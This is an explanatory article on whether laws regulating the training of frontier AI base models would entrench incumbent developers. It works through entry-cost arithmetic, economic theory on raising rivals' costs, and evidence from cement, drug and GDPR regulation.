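# Would Laws Restricting the Training of Base Models Entrench Large AI Developers?

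## What is the "ladder pulling" argument?

The "ladder pulling" argument is the objection that laws restricting the training of large AI models would protect the companies already in the lead, because they can afford to comply and newcomers cannot. The name refers to a climber who reaches the roof and pulls the ladder up so that nobody can follow. Economists call a company already selling a leading product an incumbent, and a company trying to start selling one an entrant.

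David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, made the argument at about the start of December 2026. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had just suggested that Congress take up mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a government power to block the training or release of new models. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," Sacks wrote, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. Jon Decker, who runs the advocacy group American Commitment, had used the ladder image in May. In Washington Examiner's *Don’t let government pick winners and losers on AI* (2026), he accused Anthropic of trying to "pull the ladder up" by endorsing new liability,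 disclosure laws and limits on chip exports.

Sacks and Decker predict entrenchment, meaning that the rule itself would lastingly reduce entrants' chances of challenging incumbents. If the price of chips would have kept a startup out anyway, the law did not entrench anyone. Whether Anthropic wants to keep rivals out is a separate question from whether a given law would keep them out.

### Base models, fine-tuning and open weights

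A base model is a general-purpose model produced by the first and most expensive stage of training, before anyone adapts it to a particular use. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager's 2023 proposal for government oversight, *Frontier AI Regulation*, uses the near-synonym "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks.

To make one that handles language, developers choose the structure of a neural network and fill it with parameters, which are numbers that start out more or less random. They then feed it text in small pieces called tokens (words or parts of words). At each point the network predicts the next token, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. The total cost of a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time)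 now reaches into the billions of dollars, according to *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026).

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. The procedure is much the same as in the original training, but it starts from the trained parameters and needs a small fraction of the data and computing. A legal software firm might fine-tune a general model on a few thousand annotated contracts. Developers can also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

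An outside firm's freedom to fine-tune a model depends largely on who holds the model's parameters, also called weights. Some companies keep their weights private and sell access to the model. Others publish them, which makes the model open-weight, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Developers who want an open-weight model increasingly start with the Chinese families Qwen and DeepSeek, according to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Any company with servers can host an open-weight model, so competition among hosts pushes the price toward the cost of computing.

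A small firm can therefore build on a base model without having paid to train it. The same openness worries people who want regulation. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Amodei complains that after release a developer can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse.

### Why laws count computation

Legislators who want to regulate only the most powerful models need a way to identify them, and a common choice is the amount of computation, or compute, used in training. Compute is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare the total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance, in operations per second, would then be the car's speed.

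A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. Training a model that uses all of its 1 trillion parameters on each of 17 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^26 FLOP. One chip sustaining 400 trillion operations a second would need nearly 8,000 years to do this, so developers run tens of thousands of chips at once.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set one at 10^26 operations. A company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above a law's threshold is a frontier developer under that law.

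Pistillo and colleagues give several reasons for using a compute threshold. More compute generally makes a model more capable, and nobody can train a model without it. Compute is also an objective measure that a developer can estimate before training and an inspector can verify afterwards. Their last reason is a direct answer to the ladder argument. Reaching the threshold costs millions of dollars, so it exempts small companies, universities and individual researchers.

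They also concede that compute is a rough measure of danger and that better algorithms can reduce the amount an advanced model needs. They therefore want the threshold to select models for closer scrutiny, and they want a process for updating it. Updating also matters for competition, because as computing gets cheaper, smaller and smaller firms can afford to train models that cross a fixed threshold.

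### Four kinds of rule

"Regulating training" can mean very different things for a developer.

- A disclosure rule obliges it to publish safety plans or report incidents, but it needs no permission to train or release.
- An audit rule obliges it to let an outside body check its safety practices.
- An approval rule gives a regulator or licensed body the power to stop it from training or releasing a model.
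- A training cap forbids it, and everyone else, to train a model above a set size or capability.

Each of the four imposes a compliance cost, the money and time a developer spends to meet the duty. Each can also come with grandfathering, an exemption for models or firms that existed before the rule.

Actual proposals often mix these kinds of rules. Axios reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months, which combines an audit rule with public reporting. OpenAI endorsed a version without the testing requirement. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, combines published safety frameworks and incident reports with a full licensing scheme that applies only above very high levels of revenue and AI spending, according to Zvi's AI newsletter, *AI #179 Part 2*. The proposal closest to a cap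 is in a memo by OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, summarised by Ya Libnan. They want shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each successive threshold. The cap would rise in steps, and each step would work like an approval rule.

### From Friedrich List to the US Senate

The ladder metaphor dates back at least to 1841, when the German economist Friedrich List wrote in *The National System of Political Economy* that it is a common and clever device for anyone who has reached the summit to kick away "the ladder by which he has climbed up" (Sampson Lloyd's translation). List argued that Britain had done this. It had used protective duties and restrictions on navigation to build up its manufacturing until no other nation could compete with it freely, and then preached free trade to everyone else.

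List accused the leading nation of talking newcomers out of state protection, and he wanted more of that protection for Germany. Critics of AI law instead want less state intervention, and they accuse the leading companies of turning the state against newcomers. Both complain that the leader rose under one set of conditions and recommends another to those behind. In the AI case, the ladder would be the freedom to train a large model without asking anyone's permission, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had when they trained their first ones.

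The argument's best-known target in AI is the testimony that Altman, as OpenAI's chief executive, gave to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Altman suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities (rush transcript in Hendrix, 2023; The Washington Times, 2023). When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for specific reforms, Altman first proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also asked for tests that a model must pass before deployment and for independent audits. In the terms above, he proposed both an approval rule and an audit rule.

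Altman asked for licensing at the hearing, but he and others also raised the objection that regulation could favour large companies. When Senator Peter Welch asked about the perils of a new agency, Altman named a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". He wanted a different framework for startups and open-source developers. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that a compute threshold would be the easiest line to draw, though he preferred one based on capabilities. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who also testified, warned that heavy rules could "keep out the little players". Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies usually end up under the control of the interests they regulate, and proposed letting injured people sue instead.

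Venture investors pressed this argument harder. In a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* op-ed, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) attacked a new 22-member federal board on AI safety that included no startups. It argued that more onerous rules are harder for startups, academics and hobbyists to comply with. It also compared the safety case for regulation to Microsoft's old warnings about the security of Linux, the free operating system. The firm makes its money by backing young companies, so, like OpenAI, it has a stake in the matter.

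Supporters of open-weight models have made a related case. In July 2026 nearly 150 companies signed a letter against new restrictions on such models, but Anthropic did not. *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI*, a Hindustan Times editorial, argued that Amodei's preferred remedies (chip controls, mandatory safety testing and action against distillation) favour whoever already owns the computing power. Anthropic replied that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models (Willison, 2026). Support for the letter did not split neatly by company size, since OpenAI and Google both signed it.

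### The argument as five premises

The loose version of the argument, "only big companies can afford it," is hard to assess because it combines several claims. The argument holds only if all five of the following are true.

1. The rule's cost does not shrink with the size of the firm. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) contrasts audits, a fixed cost that a large company absorbs easily, with legal liability, which grows with what a product does. A duty whose cost rose in proportion to revenue would fail this test.

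2. That cost is large beside an entrant's budget. Suppose a duty costs $5 million a year. It would take a quarter of the budget of a startup that spends $20 million, and a quarter of one percent for a challenger that spends $2 billion. The claim in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* is that only "deep-pocketed" firms could meet the proposed rules. The column also reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. Most startups could never match that, but it is what one very rich company chose to spend, and a law might ask for much less.

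3. The rule falls on entrants at least as hard as on incumbents. Anderljung and colleagues expect frontier rules to bind only a handful of well-resourced companies and to leave other developers almost untouched. Townhall's columnist fears that under an approval process keyed to model size Anthropic would clear the threshold and startups would not, which treats the threshold as a hurdle. Under a compute threshold, a developer that falls short of the line is exempt. a16z's worry is harder to dismiss: the duties would start at just the point where an open model becomes a competitive threat.

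4. Those entrants would otherwise have competed. Altman told the Senate that few companies would be able to train true frontier models "just because of the resources required". If that is right, most of the firms that a licence would deter were never going to train one, and the argument has to rest on the few that could have raised the money.

5. No other route into the market remains. A company that cannot train a base model may still fine-tune an open-weight one, or build a product on access that it buys from an incumbent. The second route leaves it dependent on the company it might want to challenge. That is why some critics tie the two issues together: Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* pairs the cost of mandatory testing with the harm that limits on open models would do to smaller firms without billion-dollar training budgets.

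A rule can satisfy some of these and not others, so the argument may be true of some of the four kinds of rule and false of others. Publishing a safety plan may cost a well-funded challenger too little to matter. Waiting months for approval could ruin a startup that has only months of cash left, even if the application is free. A cap binds the leaders too and could let others catch up, unless grandfathering lets the leaders keep models that nobody else may now build. Sacks's phrase about fixed costs fits the audits in Amodei's plan fairly well, but it fits the power to block a model much less well, because a large company cannot absorb a refusal the way it absorbs a fee.

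## How can a regulation raise the cost of entry more for newcomers than for incumbents?

A startup that wants to train a base model has to compare the money it might make with the money it must spend first. In a simple version of that comparison, it enters the market if

pV − K − F − bT > 0

where p is the chance of success, V is what success would be worth, K is the cost of training and launching the model, F is the fixed cost of complying with the rule, b is the company's monthly spending, and T is the number of months by which the rule delays the launch. Multiplying p by V gives the average payoff over many such attempts. The condition assumes that investors care only about that average, and that the company spends K, F and bT whether or not it succeeds.

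A hypothetical startup has a 10% chance of building a business worth $2 billion. Training and launch would cost it $150 million, and it spends $8 million a month. All figures in the table are illustrative.

| Case | Calculation ($ million) | Surplus ($ million) | Does it enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 200 − 150 | 50 | Yes |
| Fixed compliance cost of $10 million | 200 − 150 − 10 | 40 | Yes |
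| Fixed cost and six months' delay | 200 − 150 − 10 − 48 | −8 | No |
| Fixed cost and four months' delay | 200 − 150 − 10 − 32 | 8 | Yes |

Most of the damage comes from the delay. The startup would break even if the wait were five months. Its odds of success also matter a great deal. If investors put them at 11% instead of 10%, pV would rise by $20 million and the startup would go ahead despite the six-month wait. Nobody can estimate a startup's odds to within a percentage point, so a $10 million cost will seldom decide any one investment. It would still deter some startups whose surplus was already close to zero.

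An incumbent deciding whether to train its next model faces the same condition but can meet it more easily. Its customers are likely to try the new model, so p is higher. Revenue from the old model covers its monthly spending. It may already have written a safety plan and hired lawyers, so F is smaller. The same rule can therefore cost a newcomer more.

### Fixed costs

A fixed cost takes a smaller share of a larger company's revenue. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 study of how EU rules spread abroad, applies this reasoning to whole markets, arguing that companies are more willing to pay the fixed cost of complying with EU law if they earn more in the EU.

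A startup also pays for compliance before it knows whether it will have any revenue. If compliance costs $10 million per company and one startup in ten succeeds, startups spend $100 million on compliance for each success, while an incumbent with a working product spends $10 million. *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (2023) describes a "compliance trap" that could ruin AI startups and give tech giants an advantage. The paper attributes the trap to a lack of standard rules, which makes it hard for startups to budget, and suggests that specialist firms could spread the cost by selling compliance services to many startups. But it covers companies that apply AI, most of which are far smaller than any company training a frontier model.

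The fixed cost matters much less to a better-funded challenger. If V, K and b in the example are ten times larger and F stays at $10 million, the surplus before any rule is $500 million, and the fixed cost takes 2% of it instead of 20%. A six-month delay still takes 96%, because the bigger company spends money ten times as fast.

### Delay

An incumbent waiting for permission to release a model can keep selling its previous one, but a startup waiting to release its first model must pay salaries and computing bills while it has nothing to sell.

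Newcomers may wait longer for approval. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) models a regulator that has no favourites but still approves big companies' products faster, using the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as its running example. As evidence of harm comes in, the regulator repeatedly chooses between approving now and waiting to learn more. Because approval is hard to reverse, it approves only when the benefit outweighs both the apparent danger and the value of further evidence. It is less uncertain about a company whose products it has reviewed before, so it has less to learn by waiting. The familiar company therefore gets a quicker answer, even if its safety record is worse than average. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) also attributes larger companies' advantage partly to familiarity.

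The assumption that approval is hard to reverse fits some AI releases better than others. A regulator could order a company to switch off a model running on the company's own servers, but nobody can recall published weights. A regulator reasoning as Carpenter describes would therefore be slowest to approve an open-weight model from an unfamiliar company.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation of frontier AI, acknowledges the burden on entrants and suggests subsidising them from the fees developers pay the regulator. A subsidy could cover the startup's $10 million fixed cost and, in principle, the $48 million it spends during the delay. But it could not undo the six-month delay itself, during which competitors may have released something better. The entry condition assumes that V is fixed, so it understates the loss from a delay when products become outdated quickly.

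### Uncertainty and the cost of capital

A rule can deter entry before anyone spends money on compliance. If investors cannot tell what the rule will require, or whether it will change, they may demand a higher return for the risk. Suppose the startup's payoff is five years away, and V, its value today to investors who want a 20% annual return, is $2 billion. If uncertainty makes them want 25%, V falls to about $1.63 billion and the surplus falls from $50 million to about $13 million, even though F and T are still zero.

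Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, reviewed research across several industries and found more consistent evidence against uncertainty than against regulation itself. They write that unpredictable enforcement raises financing costs and discourages entry, especially for small and medium-sized companies. Larger companies can more easily delay an investment or change course. This supports the ladder argument in part, but it also weakens it, because a clear law might be better for entrants than years of argument about whether to have one.

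There is also evidence that uncertainty helps companies that are behind. *Policy Uncertainty, Technological Competition, and Industry Dynamism* (Keum, 2020) found that lagging firms innovated more relative to leaders when economic policy was more uncertain. Keum attributes this to laggards having a chance to overtake leaders in such periods. But laggards are already in the industry. A second-tier developer with money in the bank might be able to use that chance, while a startup that still has to raise its first $150 million might not.

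### Scarce auditors and specialists

An audit rule creates demand for the few people who can examine a frontier model. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading AI developers, said the supply of outside assessors was still at an early stage. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. Developers had done 68% of these evaluations internally, and the same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly across developers.

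If a law made every developer hire an auditor next year, audit prices would rise and developers would have to wait for an auditor, so scarcity can increase both F and T. Auditors who can choose among clients have reasons to prefer an incumbent, because they already know its systems and it will return with another model. Legal risk may also make auditors selective. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note that auditors usually have far less capital than developers, and may sensibly decline to examine the riskiest systems for fear of being sued. They want any mandate to be informed by realistic estimates of the supply of auditors, because requiring more audits than the profession can do well encourages corner-cutting.

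The shortage of auditors affects incumbents too. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release, and share a single access point with a cap on use. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, attributes these limits to evaluators' dependence on developers' goodwill. A legal right of access could ease these limits, but new auditors would still have to be trained.

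The first audit mandate in the United States, in Illinois, starts in 2028, which leaves some time for the supply of auditors to grow. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that this is enough time for auditors to prepare, and that their task is modest because they only have to check whether a developer follows its own published safety framework. Auditors would need much scarcer skills if a law required them to judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

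### Duties that begin at a threshold

A threshold protects companies below it, but it can also make them reluctant to grow past it. If a duty costs $10 million a year and begins at $500 million of revenue, a company that keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales needs another $50 million of sales to cover the cost, so it would rather stop at $499 million than reach $520 million.

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, studies France, where companies with 50 or more employees face additional labour rules. The share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. In the paper's model, companies grow by innovating, and the rules act as a tax on the profits of growing past the threshold. The paper estimates that the rules are equivalent to a 2.6% tax on profit and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%.

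They also found that the damage was confined to incremental innovation. A company that expects to cross the regulatory threshold has a reason to aim far beyond it, so that the gain is worth the extra burden. This makes the French result less worrying for frontier AI. A company trying to overtake OpenAI hopes for tens of billions of dollars in revenue and will not stay just under $500 million to avoid an audit. A developer with a modest business in specialised models might. A developer might also keep a training run just under a compute threshold if that would produce nearly the same model.

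### How a firm can gain from a rule that costs it money

A regulation can put newcomers at a disadvantage without anyone intending it, but an incumbent that could influence a rule might also choose one that raised its own costs, if the rule hurt its rivals enough. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983), the classic account of this strategy, compares it with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until its competitors give up. Raising rivals' costs doesn't require a period of losses, and it can be profitable even if the rivals survive, because rivals with higher costs produce less, and the leading company can then raise its price or take a larger share of the market. The paper lists product standards and government regulation among the possible means.

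Their model has one dominant company and a fringe of small rivals that take the market price as given. The dominant company faces residual demand, which is the demand left after the small rivals have sold all they want to at that price. A rule that raises the rivals' costs makes them sell less, so the dominant company can sell its original output at a higher price. It gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does.

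If the rule does not change what customers want, Salop and Scheffman's condition works out as follows:

(rise in rivals' marginal cost) ÷ (rise in leader's average cost) > 1 + ε / [(1 − σ) × εₛ]

Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, and σ is the leader's market share. When the price rises by 1%, customers cut their purchases by ε percent and the small rivals increase their output by εₛ percent. With invented values of 60% for σ, 1 for ε and 2 for εₛ, the right-hand side is 2.25. A rule that costs the leader $1 per unit is then profitable for it only if the rule adds more than $2.25 to its rivals' marginal cost. If the leader has 90% of the market, the rule must add more than $6, because the few remaining rivals have little output to lose and the price barely moves.

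This fits a duty that adds to the cost of serving each customer, such as screening every request to a model. It fits a safety plan or an annual audit less well. Their costs are mostly fixed, and fixed costs give a rival that stays in the market no reason to change its price. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) shows that a company can still profit from an increase in fixed costs that is as large for it as for its rivals, or even larger, if the increase drives a rival out or keeps one from entering.

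Suppose two identical companies each earn $400 million a year before fixed costs of $300 million, leaving each with a profit of $100 million. If one had the market to itself, it could charge more and would earn $900 million before fixed costs. (The ratio of 9 to 4 comes from a standard textbook model of two competing firms.) Now a rule adds $100 million a year to each company's fixed costs. Neither makes a profit any longer, so one leaves. The survivor's annual profit rises from $100 million to $500 million, even after paying the $100 million that the rule adds to its costs.

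If the rule had added only $50 million, both companies would have stayed and each would have lost $50 million. So a fixed cost benefits the incumbent only if it is big enough to exclude a competitor. Hviid and Olczak must also assume that the company behind the rule will be the one that stays. They argue that its rivals would expect this, because a company would have no reason to raise its own costs and then leave. This assumption seems safe for an AI incumbent with billions in revenue facing a startup with none.

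### Who bears the rule: developers or the companies that build on them?

Some people would rather regulate how companies use AI than how developers train it. This can burden the smaller companies that adapt base models, even if it seems easier on anyone who wants to train one. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Both can invest in safety, and they share the revenue. If the law sets a minimum level of safety for the specialist alone, the developer can stop investing in safety and leave the specialist to make up the difference.

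In the simplest version of the model, a rule can help the developer and hurt the specialist, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, which the two split equally, and improving safety costs the square of the improvement. With no rule, the developer brings the product to a safety level of 1, the specialist brings it to 2, and each makes a profit of 3. If a rule requires the specialist to reach 1.9, the developer does nothing about safety and makes 3.8, while the specialist has to do all the work and makes 0.19. The product is also slightly less safe than without the rule.

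In practice the specialist might bargain for a larger share of the revenue, as the full model allows. Laufer and colleagues found that well-chosen standards for both parties could leave both better off and make the product safer. But their model has only one general-purpose developer, so it cannot show whether a standard would keep a second one out. Other recent models have similar limits. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) leaves differences between firms to future work, and *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) considers a single AI vendor whose customers find it costly to switch.

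### When the burden falls on incumbents

Some rules make entry easier, or at least cost incumbents more. The simplest are duties that only large companies bear. The Illinois audit requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For a startup with no revenue, F is zero when it enters, though it has to expect the duty later if it succeeds. An audit costing $10 million a year forever, discounted at 20%, takes $50 million off V and so $5 million off pV. That is half the effect of a single upfront payment of $10 million, and the startup never has to raise the money from investors.

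Duties that grow with revenue work in much the same way. A charge of 2% of the business's eventual value would reduce the invented startup's expected payoff by $4 million, but the startup would pay nothing if it failed. Legal liability also tends to grow with sales, and a startup with few assets has less to lose in court than a company worth a trillion dollars. However, the startup's customers may insist that it buy insurance, which would make it pay part of the cost upfront.

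A rule can also force incumbents to give newcomers something useful. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a market with an incumbent developer, a company that builds a product on the incumbent's model, and an entrant whose rival model arrives later. The incumbent can publish technical resources that make its own model easier to adapt, but some of these also make it easier to switch to the entrant's. In this market, a law requiring full openness makes switching so attractive that the incumbent stops trying to keep the customer and raises its price while it still can, which may leave everyone worse off overall. The result depends on disclosures that customers can reuse when adapting a rival model, so a published safety plan would help an entrant much less.

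Finally, the first companies to go through a new process may have to work out what compliance means. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2016) found that the first company to bring out a new kind of medical device spent 34% longer in FDA approval than the next one, a difference of 7.2 months. An earlier version of the paper attributed the delay largely to uncertainty about procedure, since approval times for later devices fell by about 40% once the regulator had set out what an application should contain. In AI, the incumbents would probably go first, and a startup could copy the parts of their safety plans that the regulator had accepted.

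Stern's evidence on devices and Carpenter's on drugs suggest opposite conclusions, and the difference seems to depend on what the regulator learns. If it mainly learns to trust a particular company, that company keeps the advantage, but if it learns how to review a kind of product and publishes the method, all later entrants benefit. However, later entrants also have to meet whatever standard the pioneers set. If auditors came to regard Anthropic's reported $1 billion contract with Accenture as the normal way to evaluate a model, a startup would save little by going second.

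## What happened to competition when other industries were regulated?

Evidence from other industries supports the ladder argument best where newcomers had to satisfy a regulator before they could build or sell anything. After the United States tightened its air pollution law in 1990, far fewer companies entered the cement industry, and the largest existing producers probably gained. Drug regulation seems to have harmed research at small companies much more than at large ones. The European Union's privacy law had less consistent effects. After it took effect, the number of new apps fell by about half. Concentration among suppliers of web technology also rose, but that increase had mostly disappeared by the end of the year. Studies of the whole US economy disagree about whether regulation reduces business formation, and those that find an effect find a small one.

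Each of these studies has to estimate what would have happened without the law. Comparing an industry only before and after a law may attribute the effects of other changes to the law. It is better to also follow a similar group that the law did not cover, such as the same industry in another country, but such groups are often hard to find.

### When newcomers need approval first

Few companies make Portland cement, the powder that binds concrete, and each needs an expensive plant. In 2000, about 40 firms ran 116 plants in the United States. Cement costs so much to transport that most competition is local, and the median local market had four producers. *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (Ryan, 2012) studies what happened to this industry after Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990.

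The amendments required all major polluters to obtain operating permits. Owners of new plants also needed a certification, for which they had to hire environmental engineers to report on the likely effects on local air and water. Industry sources said this added $5 million to $10 million to the cost of a new plant. The government took another 12 years to finalise limits on the newly regulated pollutants. Until then, the law made it more expensive to enter the industry but not to produce cement, so it is an unusually good test of the effect of an entry requirement alone.

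In data from 1980 to 1999, Ryan counted 15 entries into local markets before the amendments and four afterwards. Weak demand is an unlikely explanation, because American cement consumption rose by 44% between 1991 and 1998 and the price, adjusted for inflation, rose by 15%. Imports tripled over the same years, as companies chose to bring in cement from abroad instead of building plants.

Ryan could not observe what each potential entrant would have paid to enter, so he inferred it from a model in which companies enter when they expect profits to exceed the cost of entry. He found the costs that made companies in the model enter as often as real ones did. On average, the cost of entry rose by 22%, from about $183 million to about $223 million.

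That increase of about $40 million is at least four times the industry's own estimate of the cost of certification. Delay and the risk of rejection might explain some of the difference, since engineers don't bill for either. But Ryan's estimate would also include the effect of anything else that discouraged new plants after 1990, because he had no unregulated cement industry for comparison.

A 22% increase in entry costs could eliminate most entry because few companies would have entered even without it, and those few had unusually low costs. In Ryan's model, a potential entrant's chance of being able to enter for less than $50 million fell from 9.6% to 3.8%. The same could be true of AI. However, the model assumes that entry costs follow a bell curve, and 19 entries are too few to test that assumption at the low end, where it matters most.

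Ryan then simulated a local market with two incumbents and two potential entrants. With the higher entry cost, the market had four competitors 40% less often and the price of cement was about 2% higher. The present value of the larger incumbent's profits rose by $33 million, or 6%. This estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of $19 million, but it is well above the $5 million to $10 million that an existing plant had to spend on its own permit. If it is right, the largest producers gained overall from the law, even after paying for permits.

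When Ryan simulated a market with no incumbents, profits fell by about a quarter because every company had to pay the higher entry cost. An entry barrier therefore mainly benefits companies that entered before it existed. Ryan did not count the benefits of cleaner air, so his results do not show that the law was a mistake.

Drug companies have needed the FDA's approval for much longer. The agency began reviewing the safety of new drugs before sale in 1938, and in 1962 Congress also required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, estimated how FDA rules affected companies with different research budgets, using productivity trends in the United Kingdom as a control. If research had become less productive everywhere because scientists had already made the easy discoveries, productivity would have fallen at British companies too, so Thomas could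 attribute any additional American decline to the FDA.

He found that smaller American companies suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest had only moderate declines and apparently benefited overall, because they faced less competition and sold more. The theory of raising rivals' costs predicts this pattern. Comparing British and American companies provides better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, although it assumes that both groups would have followed similar trends without the FDA's rules.

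Stern found that pioneers in medical devices waited longer for approval than their followers. This does not necessarily contradict Thomas, because Stern compared only companies that had applied for approval and did not measure how many others the system deterred. A startup could wait less time than the pioneer did and still be worse off than it would have been with no approval system.

### When a law covers nearly everyone

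The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018. It limits what companies may do with EU residents' personal data and covers companies anywhere in the world that target those residents. Companies don't need permission to launch a product, but those that break the rules can be fined up to 4% of their global revenue.

In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the vendors that supply websites with advertising, video hosting, visitor statistics and similar services. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites, appearing as a French user, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. One week after the GDPR took effect, the average site had cut its vendors from 14.5 to about 12.5.

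Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones. Johnson and colleagues measured the effect on market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal companies score 1,000. The index for web technology rose by 17% in a week, from 146 to 171, and in advertising it rose by 25%. When a site that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's dropped one of the two, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Without Google and Facebook, concentration among the remaining vendors would have fallen by 6%.

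Users' choices do not seem to explain the increase, because concentration rose both on sites that asked visitors for consent and on sites that did not. The websites themselves seem to have preferred the biggest vendors, perhaps because those vendors offered better products or seemed legally safer. So a law can favour incumbents through their customers' decisions, even if every supplier can afford to comply.

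By the end of 2018, the number of vendors per site and overall concentration had both returned to about their earlier levels. Among the largest categories, only advertising was still noticeably more concentrated, by 6%. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have cut vendors in May for fear of penalties and added them back when none came. The study therefore cannot show what a strictly enforced law would have done to competition. It also has no data on prices.

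The effect on apps lasted longer. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, but this did little damage by itself because those apps accounted for only about 3% of usage.

The fall in entry was more serious. After the GDPR, the number of new apps per quarter was 47% lower. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell by 44%, and the number that reached 100,000 fell by 40%. If developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed, they would mostly have abandoned the bad ones, and these numbers would have fallen much less. A rule that deters the least promising entrants can therefore eliminate many future successes, because nobody knows beforehand which entrants will succeed. AI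 investors may be better than app developers at predicting which ventures will succeed, since they study a few companies closely before spending hundreds of millions of dollars. But if they are not, the loss of one apparently mediocre startup could matter a great deal.

Janßen and colleagues could not find a control group for measuring the GDPR's effect on apps. Among apps from EU developers, 42% disappeared in the year after the GDPR, compared with between 38% and 50% in six countries outside the EU. They argue that the law affected developers everywhere, and several details support them. Apps that asked for sensitive permissions were about twice as likely to disappear within a quarter as other apps. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app.

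The case that the GDPR caused the whole decline in entry is weaker. Entry started falling in both Google's and Apple's app stores before the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues attribute this to developers anticipating the law, but entry might also have slowed because the market was maturing. Some of the decline also had nothing to do with compliance costs. The GDPR restricted targeted advertising, and 38% of the surveyed developers who relied on advertising said their revenue had fallen. A law that only required them to publish a privacy plan would not have had that effect.

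The two GDPR studies also measure different things. A market can lose half of its new products while the leaders' shares hardly change, at least until the missing products would have grown large enough to challenge them. Low concentration a few months after a law is therefore weak evidence that the law did not entrench the leaders.

### Do small companies pay more across the whole economy?

The ladder argument depends on compliance taking a larger share of a small company's budget than of a large one's. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) tested this by estimating how much of each company's wage bill pays for compliance work. The researchers scored 19,636 job tasks by how closely each related to regulation, then combined the scores with a survey of about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. By their most conservative measure, the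 average company spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance.

The share of wages spent on compliance was highest in companies with around 500 employees, where it was 47% higher than in the smallest companies and 18% higher than in the largest. If the smallest companies spent 1% of wages on compliance, those with around 500 employees would spend 1.47% and the largest about 1.25%. The smallest companies therefore spent the smallest share, which contradicts the simple version of the ladder argument.

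Trebbi and colleagues explain this with two opposing effects. Many laws exempt small companies or impose lighter requirements on them, so the burden grows as a company outgrows its exemptions. Beyond about 500 employees, fixed costs become less important, because a large company can assign its compliance work to a few specialists. The researchers found no evidence that regulators were more lenient towards small companies when enforcing the rules.

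A mid-sized company has lost the exemptions that small companies get but doesn't yet have the economies of scale of large ones. An AI challenger that has just trained its first model above a compute threshold and has little revenue could be in the same position. The peak at 500 employees reflects the exemptions accumulated in American law, so there is no reason to expect the burden of an AI law to peak at the same size.

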